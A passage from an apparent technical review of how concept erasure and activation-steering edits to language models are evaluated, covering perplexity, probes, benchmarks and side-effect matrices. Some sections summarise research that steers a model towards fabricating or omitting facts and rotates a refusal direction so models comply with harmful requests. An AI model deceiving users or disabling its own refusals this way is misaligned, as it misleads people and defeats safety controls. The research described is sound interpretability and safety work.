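| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
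| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Assuming four bytes per token, LEACE's 1.04 extra bits per byte on LLaMA 7B would multiply perplexity by about 18, and SAL's 2.55 would multiply it by about 1,200. SAL made all seven models worse at predicting text than the unigram model. LEACE did the same to three of the four Pythia models, but every LLaMA model's loss stayed well below the unigram model's.

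Random erasure had almost no effect except in Pythia 160M, which has the fewest dimensions. *LEACE* concludes that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The random-erasure control only partly supports this conclusion, because it removes the same number of directions but doesn't match how much the activations vary along them or how sensitive the output is to them.

In LLaMA, the loss after LEACE rises with model size, even though the larger models start from a lower loss. Larger models might depend more on grammar, but they also have more layers and so undergo more edits. The Pythia models show no steady trend.

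### Erasing it from one layer of BERT

*LEACE* also repeated the amnesic probing experiment of Elazar and colleagues on BERT, this time erasing part of speech from one layer at a time and measuring how much each edit lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words and raised its loss. The layer where erasure did the most damage depended on the method. INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE, which removed 17, did only mild damage up to layer 8 and the most at layer 11.

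INLP's peak at layer 6 is hard to interpret. The edit removed almost half of BERT's 768 dimensions, and layer 6 may be where removing that many does the most damage, whichever dimensions they are. The random control can't test this explanation because it removed only 18 dimensions. A control that removed 360 random dimensions from each layer could test it.

LEACE's peak is better evidence about part of speech, and *LEACE* takes it to mean that the concept's causal effect is concentrated in layer 11. But part of speech might matter just as much in earlier layers, if BERT mostly repairs the damage from edits there before the output. LEACE leaves nonlinear traces of the concept in place, and BERT could use them to recover the part of speech. BERT has many layers in which to do this after an edit at layer 3, but hardly any after an edit at layer 11. Scrubbing every layer prevents much of this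 recovery, which may be one reason why its effects are so large.

### How much of the extra loss is collateral?

A higher loss alone does not show more collateral damage to other useful features, though *LEACE* interprets SAL's higher loss this way. A model that properly uses grammatical information must predict worse without it, so a more thorough erasure would raise the loss further even if it damaged nothing else.

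At the first edited layer, though, thoroughness can't explain the gap. SAL and LEACE map the same directions to zero there, so their outputs contain the same information. SAL does more damage because it leaves that information in a form that the later layers, which are not retrained, process incorrectly. From the second edited layer on, the two methods receive different activations, so the equivalence no longer holds exactly.

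Part of SAL's disadvantage may also be easy to fix. LEACE preserves the average activation, while SAL has no constant term and so sets the average to zero along the erased directions. Adding the constant would not change SAL's projection, so comparing the corrected version with LEACE would show how much of the gap comes from the projection.

A model that had lost only its grammatical information could still predict tokens from how common they are. Any loss above the unigram baseline must therefore come from badly wrong predictions, not just from missing information. For Pythia 12B, the loss exceeds this baseline by at least 0.54 bits per byte with LEACE and 2.03 with SAL.

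A rough calculation gives a tighter limit. Suppose an edit destroyed a model's ability to predict the next word's part of speech, but the model could still choose the word as well as before if given the part of speech. Guessing uniformly among 18 tags takes log₂ 18 = 4.2 bits per token, so the loss could rise by at most that much, or about 1.04 bits per byte at four bytes per token. LEACE's increase on LLaMA 7B is about at this limit, and its increases on the other six models range from 1.18 to 2.93. SAL's range from 2.54 to 4.07. The limit isn't strict, because the parts of speech of earlier words also help the model predict meaning. For example, whether "duck" was a noun or a verb affects which noun comes next. Still, most of the increase under SAL is probably collateral damage, and so is a good part of the increase under LEACE in the larger Pythia models.

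In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) suppressed one part of speech at a time in Gemma-2-2B and compared how much this raised perplexity with how selective the suppression was. They edited either the model's own neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the other classes.

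| Method | Neurons: perplexity increase | Neurons: selectivity | Features: perplexity increase | Features: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 22.87 | 0.115 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Range masking | 2.26 | 0.151 | 0.74 | 0.052 |
| AURA | 1.20 | 0.063 | 0.36 | 0.406 |
| Adaptive dampening | 1.16 | 0.157 | 0.53 | 0.095 |
| APP | 0.57 | 0.224 | 0.34 | 0.302 |

Full masking sets the neurons most active for the target concept to zero. APP (attenuation via posterior probabilities) shrinks each activation according to how likely it is to have come from the target concept rather than another. When applied to neurons, full masking raised perplexity 40 times as much as APP and was half as selective. The size of a perplexity increase is therefore a poor measure of how much of the intended concept an edit removed.

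Perplexity is of limited use for choosing between good methods. On autoencoder features, APP and AURA, which shrinks each feature by a fixed factor, increased perplexity by almost the same amount, but AURA was clearly more selective. Across five datasets and five versions of the representation, APP always increased perplexity least, while AURA was most often the most selective. These comparisons don't hold the on-target effect equal, so APP's smaller increases may come partly from milder edits.

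### Corpus perplexity under steering

The source of a steering vector can greatly affect perplexity. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct towards or away from two kinds of deception, fabricating facts and omitting them. Some vectors came from prompts that told the model to deceive, and others from prompts that only gave it a reason to, such as a looming fine. For each kind of prompt, Luikham computed one vector from activations at the last token of the prompt and another from activations across the reply, then added the vectors at every token in layers 19 to 32.

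The table shows the vectors for inducing omission. The perplexities are for WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two columns are a judge model's scores, out of 100, for replies to prompts that gave a reason to deceive.

| Source of vector | Perplexity at strength 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.5 | Omission at 1.5 | Coherence at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.81 | 50 | 100 |
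| Instructed, last prompt token | 5.56 | 8.19 | 14.05 | 81 | 91 |
| Instructed, reply | 5.61 | 11.29 | 79.64 | 86 | 80 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | 5.35 | 7.71 | 15.89 | 97 | 95 |
| Spontaneous, reply | 6.16 | 56.78 | 11,146 | 86 | 76 |

Six random vectors never raised perplexity above 6.09. The deception vectors are normalised, so they all add a step of the same length at a given strength, yet at strength 1.5 perplexity ranges from 14 to 11,146 across them. The comparison with random vectors is less controlled, because deception vectors from neighbouring layers probably point in similar directions and add up over 14 layers, while random vectors drawn separately for each layer would partly cancel.

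The difference remains when the on-target effects are about equal. The spontaneous last-token vector at strength 1 gave an omission score of 88 and a perplexity of 7.71. The spontaneous reply vector at strength 1.5 gave a similar omission score, 86, but a perplexity over 1,400 times as high, which means its loss was about 7.3 nats per token higher.

A perplexity of 11,146 suggests a model that can no longer write, but the judge rated its replies 76 for coherence. That rating is probably generous. In a check on a sample of replies, those the judge scored below 90 averaged 50 from the judge and 24 from a human. Even so, the two measures disagree about more than the size of the damage. Subtracting the same vector at strength 1.5, to suppress omission, gave a lower perplexity of 1,313 and also a lower coherence score of 56. The judge and the corpus therefore rank these two edits in opposite orders.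 (The subtraction also failed at its purpose, since the omission score rose from 50 to 75.)

Part of the explanation may be that perplexity on WikiText-2 rises whenever the model assigns low probability to the next token of an encyclopedia article, whereas the model's own replies can consist of the kind of text that the vector makes more likely. If so, corpus perplexity is a fair measure of how much general ability to predict text the model has lost, but a poor guide to how readable its replies will be.

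### Own-text perplexity and a reconstruction control

Simai and colleagues measured own-text perplexity while steering Qwen2.5-7B away from toxic language. They edited the final hidden vector at every step, generated 20 tokens for each of 1,000 prompts, and scored the continuations with the unedited model. To compare the methods more fairly, they chose strengths at which the continuations stayed about equally close in topic to the prompts. At the strongest setting, MiMiC and their own method both cut toxicity from 0.163 to 0.018. Perplexity rose from 3.44 to 7.66 with MiMiC and to 6.86 with their method, a cross-entropy difference of 0.11 nats per token between the two.

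Part of both increases is intended. Where the unedited model would continue a prompt with an insult, it gives a polite continuation a lower probability, which raises own-text perplexity. At equal toxicity, the intended part should be roughly similar for the two methods, so the difference between the two increases is more informative than either increase alone.

Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder. An encoder compresses the activation into a code meant to contain everything except the concept, and a decoder rebuilds an activation from the code and a chosen label, here "non-toxic". When they replaced each activation with the rebuilt one, using a code of 512 numbers, perplexity rose to 2,807. They then ran the autoencoder without changing the label, and the text degraded in the same way. The damage therefore came from imperfect reconstruction, not from the change of concept. Without this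 control, one might have concluded that toxicity is too entangled with everything else for any edit to remove it safely.

A larger code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more positions, brought the perplexity of replacement down to 10.9. Toxicity was 0.050 with steering and 0.145 when the autoencoder only reconstructed the activation, so most of the fall from 0.163 was due to steering. The version they recommend avoids most of the reconstruction error by decoding the same code with both labels and adding only the difference to the original activation:

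h′ = h + β[decoded with target label − decoded with source label].

The same change helped in steering Llama-2-7B towards the opposite gender in continuations of short biographies. The table gives the perplexity of the continuations and how many of their words mark each gender.

| Edit | Own-text perplexity | Target-gender words | Source-gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 27 | 13 |
| Full replacement | 8.97 | 8 | 0 |
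| Difference only, β = 1 | 2.46 | 39 | 0 |
| Vector addition | 2.36 | 32 | 3 |
| MiMiC | 3.53 | 109 | 0 |

An edit that switched every gendered word and changed nothing else would give about 40 target-gender words and no source-gender words. The difference method comes very close to this. MiMiC produced nearly three times the expected number of target-gender words, and replacement produced only a fifth of it. Perplexity is worse for both of these edits, but it doesn't show whether an edit produced too many gendered words or too few. Perplexity is also better for vector addition than for the difference method, although vector addition left three source-gender words in place.

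Small differences in own-text perplexity also need caution because the same model can generate different text on different hardware. Simai and colleagues always took the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable, yet 232 of 1,000 continuations from the unedited model changed when they switched to another type of graphics processor. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, and everything after it may then differ. The team therefore compared edits only within a single run on a single processor.

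## Probes for attributes that should survive

Probes give more specific information about what an edit damaged than KL divergence and perplexity, which only measure how much the edit changes a model's predictions. The tester lists attributes the edit should leave alone, trains a probe for each one, and compares the probes' accuracy before and after the edit.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, tested whether vocabulary survived the removal of grammatical structure. It should, because translating single words takes no grammar. They trained small English-to-Japanese translation models and used LEACE at every layer to remove the structure. A linear probe then translated each sentence's content words from the model's encoding of the sentence, and a sentence counted as correct only if every word was right. Accuracy fell from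 90.1% to 88.8% when they removed phrase boundaries and to 90.0% when they removed grammatical dependencies. In one pruned version of the model, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2%, although the 81.2% figure varied by about five points between training runs.

### Frozen and refitted probes

After an edit, one can keep the original probe frozen or refit it on the edited activations. A frozen probe tests whether a classifier trained before the edit still works, while a refitted probe tests whether a new classifier can still recover the attribute. Refitting suits the employer who will train a new profession classifier on the edited biographies. A frozen probe is closer to what happens inside the language model, because the layers above the edit keep their old weights.

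Simai and colleagues used both frozen and refitted probes when testing steering methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, they steered away from toxicity and measured how well a frozen probe still identified a prompt's topic. On Llama-2-7B, they steered towards the opposite gender and refitted a probe for profession. "Replacement" in the table is their autoencoder method, which rebuilds the whole activation with the concept's label swapped.

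| Edit | Topic accuracy, frozen probe (Qwen) | Profession accuracy, refitted probe (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 56.2% |
| Mean matching | 47.9% | 56.2% |
| Vector addition | 40.1% | 56.2% |
| MiMiC | 41.7% | 54.4% |
| Replacement | 44.8% | 49.5% |

Vector addition looks like the most harmful edit in the first column but harmless in the second. Replacement does worst in the second column but better than both vector addition and MiMiC in the first. The columns differ in model, attribute and kind of probe, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a closer comparison, using BERT and the biographies, converting activations to the male version with the autoencoder cut profession accuracy from 80.5% to 78.2% with a frozen probe, but only to 80.0% with a refitted one.

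### Why invertible edits look harmless

There is a simple reason why vector addition cost the refitted probe nothing. Take an affine edit f(h) = Ah + b with A invertible, and any affine probe w·h + c. Give a new probe the weights w′ = A^(−T)w and the constant c′ = c − w′·b. Then

w′·f(h) + c′ = w′·Ah + w′·b + c − w′·b = w·h + c.

Affine probes can therefore produce every score after the edit that they could produce before it, and the same argument applied to the inverse edit shows that they can't produce any new ones. So the best refitted affine probe does exactly as well as the best original one for every attribute.

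The language model itself isn't refitted to the edited representations as a probe is. An extreme example is the edit f(h) = −h, applied just before the prediction head in a model whose final normalization has no constant term. It changes the sign of every token's score, so the least likely token becomes the most likely. A refitted probe can score as well as before by changing the sign of its weights. Adding a vector of any size is also invertible, so refitted probes at the edited layer would show no loss even if the vector were large enough to turn the output into nonsense.

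The proof requires that the same map apply to every input and that the probe be free to use any weights. Most probes in practice penalise large weights. If an edit shrinks a direction by a factor of 1,000, a probe needs weights 1,000 times as large to read it, and a squared penalty grows a millionfold. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) points out that a penalised probe remains equivalent only if the penalty changes along with the activations. A refitted probe's results can therefore suggest that an edit removed information when it is still there but takes larger weights to read.

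In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) tested an invertible edit built from a conceptor, a matrix fitted to the activations of texts that show some behaviour. The edit multiplies each direction by 1/(1 + α²λ), which can be small but never zero. Here λ measures how much those activations vary along the direction, and α sets the strength of the edit. For seven behaviours in three models, the researchers trained new probes to distinguish the behaviour from its opposite. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.893 both before and after the edit. Erasing one direction with LEACE cut accuracy to 0.663, while removing one random direction left it at 0.893.

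The edit barely moved the activations in that test, so a frozen probe might not have detected much either. Their experiment with generated text is more informative about the model's behaviour. It doubled each activation's distance from the behaviour's mean activation, with and without the conceptor. Both versions are invertible, so ideal refitted probes would perform equally well on both, but 285 of 480 pairs of replies differed. The conceptor had no consistent effect on the behaviour it was meant to suppress.

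A probe can also miss information that an invertible edit has only rearranged. After Simai and colleagues edited Qwen's activations with MiMiC, newly trained neural-network probes detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% on the unedited activations. A prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so MiMiC seemed to have removed nearly all other information about toxicity. But when they inverted the edit and trained the probes again, accuracy was 84.9%.

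The proof does not fully apply here, because MiMiC's map depends on the class of the input. The same is probably true of the versions of mean matching and vector addition in that experiment. After those edits, the probes detected toxicity with 99.2% and 100% accuracy, well above the unedited level. The edits may have moved toxic and harmless inputs differently, so that the movement itself revealed the class. Either way, a drop in a refitted probe's accuracy does not prove that the information is gone.

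### Gender and profession in biographies

*LEACE* contains a small experiment in which refitting changes the conclusion. It erased gender from BERT's last-layer activations for the biographies, then predicted each person's profession with logistic regression. It also measured how unequally the classifier treated women and men by comparing their true-positive rates, the share of a profession's members whom the classifier labels correctly. The gap for each profession is the women's rate minus the men's, and the gaps for all 28 professions are combined as a root mean square.

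| Classifier | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

*LEACE* is unclear about which classifier the middle row uses. It describes the classifier as fitted to the edited activations, but then reports refitting as a further step. The numbers make most sense if the middle row uses the original classifier without refitting. In that case, refitting recovers 0.8 of the two points lost, so for that part of the loss, the edit changed only the form of the information. A linear classifier can no longer read the information behind the remaining 1.2 points, though some of that loss may be intended.

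Refitting improves the accuracy but nearly doubles the gap. An employer who cares about equal treatment might prefer the frozen classifier, even though the refitted one makes better use of the information that survived the edit.

A linear classifier can relearn unequal treatment from activations in which gender is not linearly readable, because erasure makes the average activations of women and men equal across the whole dataset, not within each profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that a useful linear classifier then can't give women and men the same average score within every profession. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. A score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, regardless of gender, would average 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Erasure requires these averages to be equal,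 so the score has to differ between women and men in the same profession. If the difference is the same in both professions, women's scores must average 0.6 lower than those of their male colleagues. The theorem concerns average scores and doesn't determine the size of the true-positive-rate gap, but it explains why erasing gender overall doesn't necessarily close that gap.

*LEACE* also plots how well a classifier can recover gender after edits by LEACE, INLP and RLACE against the mean squared distance each method moved the activations. RLACE trains a projection against a classifier that tries to recover gender. Only LEACE reached chance accuracy with a small edit. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. The plot doesn't show profession or any other attribute that should survive, so distance is a proxy for collateral damage. *LEACE* reports profession accuracy only for its own method, so it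 is unclear whether the methods that moved the activations further also reduced profession accuracy more.

### Letting a probe choose what to remove

INLP uses a probe to choose which directions to remove, and this can damage features other than the target concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) argues that a probe trained to predict a concept will also put weight on features that correlate with it, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Projecting out the probe's direction then removes part of those other features, and further rounds can destroy them completely. *LEACE* cites this result to explain why applying INLP at many layers makes a model produce gibberish.

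The two-coordinate example used earlier for edit distance shows how this can happen. Because x₂ has no covariance with the concept, removing x₁ is enough to erase the concept. But logistic regression gives x₁ a weight of 1.30 and x₂ a weight of −0.90, because x₂ helps correct the prediction from x₁. Projecting out this direction leaves a mixture of x₁ and x₂ that still covaries with the concept. A second round of INLP removes that mixture too, leaving nothing of x₂, whereas LEACE would have left x₂ intact.

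SAL and LEACE avoid this problem by using covariances instead of a probe's weights. But when the task covaries with the concept, erasing the concept still removes some information about the task. Later erasers address this in different ways.

### SPLINCE

SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE, erases the concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. With binary labels, it can do this only if the covariance vectors of the task and the concept are not parallel.

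In the two-coordinate example, suppose the task is to predict the original value of x₁. LEACE replaces x₁ with 0.6x₂, whose covariance with the original x₁ is 0.36. SPLINCE has to keep that covariance at 1, so it replaces x₁ with 1.67x₂. Both replacements are multiples of x₂, so a refitted probe with no penalty does equally well with either. SPLINCE only makes the surviving signal larger, and it raises the mean squared distance from 0.64 to 1.78.

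A larger signal helps a probe trained with a penalty on its weights, because the probe can detect the signal with smaller weights. A larger signal may also help a frozen probe, whose weights suit the signal's original strength, but an edit can make the signal too strong for those weights, as SPLINCE did with factual gender in Llama 2.

Holstege and colleagues tested the penalised case on biographies, with a BERT model they had fine-tuned to recognise professors. They progressively strengthened the link between being a professor and being male in the training data, erased gender, refitted a penalised logistic regression, and tested it on data without the link. SPLINCE's advantage over SAL and LEACE grew as the link got stronger, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the combination of profession and gender where accuracy was lowest. They found the same pattern when they erased a text's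 language and tried to preserve its toxicity. SPLINCE also did best on two of three frozen Llama models when the task was to identify which profession a pronoun referred to.

However, SPLINCE is still subject to the conflict that He and colleagues describe. It equalises the averages for women and men overall and keeps the linear signal for profession, so gender must remain linearly readable within at least one profession. Their own method, TC-LEACE, instead removes the concept within each task class and allows any association between the classes to remain. They tested it on chest X-rays, with collapsed lung as the diagnosis to preserve and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to hide. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost with LEACE.

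### MANCE

SPLINCE and TC-LEACE both need labels for the attribute that should survive. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) presents a method that is meant to protect unlabelled attributes too. Like *Why Steering Works*, it assumes that natural activations lie near a low-dimensional surface. An edit along this surface should then preserve more than an edit that leaves it.

For each activation, MANCE finds the nearest unedited activations and computes the main directions in which they vary. It trains a neural-network probe for the concept and takes the gradient of the probe's output, the direction that changes the prediction fastest. It keeps only the part of this gradient that lies along the local directions, giving more weight to those with more variation, and removes some of the activation's component along the resulting direction. The step is at most a set fraction of the average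 distance to the neighbours. MANCE repeats this many times and retrains the probe every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose others. A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and a projection that reduces differences in covariance between the classes.

The evaluation covers 13 language models and three concepts, each paired with a control attribute that should survive: gender with profession, sycophancy with answer preference, and safety with helpfulness. For each of the 39 combinations of model and concept, Avitan and colleagues set a limit on the drop in control accuracy, in percentage points, then picked the step of each method that erased the concept best within that limit. Leakage in the table is a new neural-network probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, averaged over the combinations where the method met the limit.

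| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | Combinations within limit | Leakage, 5-point limit | Combinations within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 13.7 | 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 4.0 | 39 |
| MANCE++, unrestricted steps | 5.7 | 20 | 10.0 | 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 38 |

This is another matched comparison in reverse. MANCE++ does clearly better than the rest, but LEACE and INLP aim only to stop linear probes, so a neural network was bound to recover some of the erased information. The row for Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear eraser, is doubtful because another table in *MANCE* shows it meeting the 1-point limit in only 13 combinations. Iterative methods also have an advantage over LEACE because they can pick the best of many steps, while LEACE gets one attempt. Each language test set had 2,400 examples, so an accuracy near 50% has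 a standard error of about one point, which is as large as the strictest limit.

The unrestricted version follows the full gradient instead of staying close to natural activations. It leaked more and met the 1-point limit in only 20 combinations. Avitan and colleagues attribute the difference to the restriction on direction. But some of the benefit could come from how MANCE++ sets its step size, which it adapts to the distance of the neighbours, while the unrestricted version uses one step size for every activation.

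### Targeted probe perturbation

SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark for sparse autoencoders, combines the on-target and off-target effects into one score. Its targeted probe perturbation test starts with a dataset that has several classes, such as professions, and trains a linear probe for each class. For each class it then finds the autoencoder features that matter most to that class's probe, sets them to zero, and measures the accuracy of all the probes without refitting them. The score is

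(average drop in the target class's probe) − (average drop in the other classes' probes).

If removing the "nurse" features lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 30 points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 4, the score is 26. A high score indicates that the autoencoder keeps the classes in separate features.

The test uses every class in turn as the target and as a control, so nobody has to choose the controls by hand. But subtracting the two drops hides their size. An edit that lowered the nurse probe by 45 points and the others by 19 would also score 26, despite doing almost five times as much collateral damage. Reporting the two averages separately would fix this. Because the probes are frozen, the score also counts an attribute as damaged even if the edit only changed how the model represents it.

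### What probes can miss

Probes cover only the attributes that someone chose to list, and that choice can determine the result. In *MANCE*, Avitan and colleagues used an image model and photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes. They erased each attribute twice, once with the five most correlated attributes as controls and once with the five least correlated. When the target was whether the person was male, the most correlated controls included lipstick and heavy makeup. MANCE++ lost at most one point of control accuracy for 39 of the 40 attributes with the least correlated controls, but for only 19 with the most correlated.

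Even a well-chosen list of controls probably covers only a small share of what an edit can affect. If an edit damages a third of all attributes, roughly the lowest rate of side effects that Ong and colleagues found, five randomly chosen controls would miss all the damage about 13% of the time. When they do catch some, they give little information about what else is affected.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the attribute, as the part-of-speech results for BERT illustrate. An edit may therefore lower the probe's accuracy without changing the output, because it destroys an attribute that later layers don't use. A more worrying error is for the probe to miss the loss of an attribute that the model does use. Suppose a model represents profession in two separate sets of directions, and its later layers use only the first. An edit that wipes out the first set would leave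 the model unable to use profession, but a probe refitted after the edit could be just as accurate as before by using the second set.

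## Task scores and judged behaviour

Unlike KL divergence, perplexity and probes, benchmark accuracy measures whether the model's whole answer is right. An edit can shift the probabilities at every step of a solution without changing the final number, or it can change one early word and make the rest of the solution wrong.

Model compression, which simplifies a model's weights to save memory, can affect accuracy differently at the same KL from the original model. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compressed Gemma-3-4B with two methods that delete weights. At a KL of 0.10 nats on school mathematics problems, the two methods changed the most likely next token about equally often, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

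### Answers that change places

Accuracy can also stay about the same while many individual answers change. The best-known evidence again comes from compressed models, not representation edits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) rounded models' weights in six ways and tested the models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the multiple-choice figures by 20% to 40%.

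Gains nearly cancel losses even though a random change to a right answer always makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer usually leaves it wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers are therefore easier to change. One method of rounding to 4 bits changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

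Suppose the model starts with 60% of its answers right. If 5.0% of those become wrong, accuracy loses 0.6 × 5.0 = 3.0 points. Of the wrong answers, 13.2% also change, which is 0.4 × 13.2 = 5.3% of all answers. If a third of these become correct, accuracy gains 1.8 points. The net fall is only 1.2 points, although 4.8% of answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, more than a third of the changed wrong answers become correct, so the gains offset even more of the losses.

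Unlike compression, which is meant to leave every answer unchanged, steering is meant to change some, so flips on a test of the steered behaviour may be intended. Flips on an unrelated test are side effects, except for those that would have happened without the edit. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressing a small decision-making model, estimates how many flips happen without compression by rerunning the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and row orders. Steering studies could use the same check, since Simai and colleagues found that even a change of processor altered many of an unedited model's continuations.

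Flips also help show whether a change in accuracy is real. Suppose an edit changes 12 of 100 answers, nine from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by six points, but if each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 90 to 30, which chance could not plausibly explain.

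### Benchmarks around a circle

Most steering studies report accuracy at a few strengths. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, covered the whole range of their edit, which rotates activations within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane, b₁, is a direction for refusal. The other, b₂, comes from the way that direction varies between layers. If h_P is the part of the activation h that lies in the plane, steering to the angle θ gives

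f(h) = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖(b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ).

This leaves the length of h unchanged. As θ goes through a full circle, the model moves from refusing harmful requests to complying with them, then back to refusing.

Vu and Nguyen tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at steering angles 10° apart, on six benchmarks cut to 100 questions each. Accuracy mostly stayed near the unsteered level and was often above it. But Qwen2.5-3B did worse on all the benchmarks between 160° and 280°. They suggest that another feature dominates that part of the plane, and that small models are more prone to such interference.

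The scores above the unsteered level are weak evidence of improvement. If an edit flips 10 of 100 answers at random, accuracy typically moves up or down by about three points. With 36 angles and six benchmarks, each model has 216 chances to score above its baseline. The fall in Qwen2.5-3B's scores is harder to attribute to chance because it spans a long arc of angles and every benchmark, although neighbouring angles are tested on the same questions and so are not independent tests.

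Part of that fall came from the scoring. On the mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B often reached the right number but wrote it in the wrong format. A strict scoring rule marked these answers wrong, while a flexible one, which takes the last number in the reply, gave much higher scores. A wrong format is still a side effect of steering, but it is a far smaller problem than losing the ability to do arithmetic.

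Scores stayed level in the other models, but the benchmark runs used an adaptive version of the method, which rotates an activation only if it has a positive component along the refusal direction. Activations from harmless prompts tend to have a negative component, so the edit probably left many of them unchanged on the benchmark questions. The level scores are therefore good evidence that the condition protects ordinary inputs, but weaker evidence that the rotation itself is harmless. Without the condition, the two 3B models wrote incoherent text over a wide range of rotation angles, while models with 7 to 14 billion parameters remained coherent at every angle.

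### Side effects on safety behaviour

Knowledge and reasoning tests may also miss the side effects of an edit. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, measured side effects on 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattery. It tested edits meant to reduce refusal, hallucination or bias in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

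The comparison includes five steering methods:

- DIM projects out the difference between two class means at every layer.
- ACE also removes the component along that difference, but replaces it with its average value on the negative examples instead of zero.
- CAA adds a difference of means, computed from multiple-choice prompts, to the tokens after the instruction.
- PCA adds the direction along which activations from contrasting prompts vary most.
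- LAT adds a similar direction, computed from differences between random pairs of activations, at several layers.

Two numbers summarise each edit. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves on the target, (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score), averaged over the target's datasets. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore counts as 0.5. Entanglement is the root mean square change on all the other datasets:

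entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²).

Changes of +0.10, −0.10 and 0 on three datasets give an entanglement of 0.082, even though their average is zero. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also counts improvements as damage.

Siu and colleagues found that entanglement on reasoning stayed below 2% whichever behaviour they steered. On social behaviours and on moral and political judgement, it exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models. Edits meant to reduce hallucination moved political views by up to 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another. Someone who checked only the reasoning scores would have missed nearly all of these changes. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) likewise found that steering towards traits not explicitly about refusal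 changed how readily models complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones.

Siu and colleagues also rank methods by effectiveness divided by entanglement, which can favour edits that do little. In Qwen, LAT scored 8.37 for reducing bias and DIM scored 4.62 for reducing refusal. But bias edits never achieved 20% of the possible improvement, while DIM achieved more than half of the possible improvement on refusal. Comparing methods at equal effectiveness would avoid this problem.

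### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues replaced the chosen list of benchmarks with a table that has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each of the 67 measured behaviours. They first discarded steering vectors that didn't change their target behaviour, which left 52 each for Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B. The 96 test prompts came from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a side effect can appear only where the affected behaviour can occur.

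For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate. Every sampled reply had to pass two tests. Its own-text perplexity could rise by at most 20%, and a measure of how much of its content was unique had to stay above a minimum. The second test detects repetition, which perplexity misses. They then generated four replies to each prompt at each of five strengths, and the judge model scored every reply.

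The next step fits a straight line to the 20 scores for each prompt. If s is the score at strength α, and ᾱ is the average strength, the slope is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)².

The side effect, in points on the judge's scale, is the average slope over all prompts multiplied by the width of the range of strengths. For example, a slope of 2 over a range from −0.06 to 0.06 gives 0.24 points. The scale runs from 1 to 4 for most behaviours.

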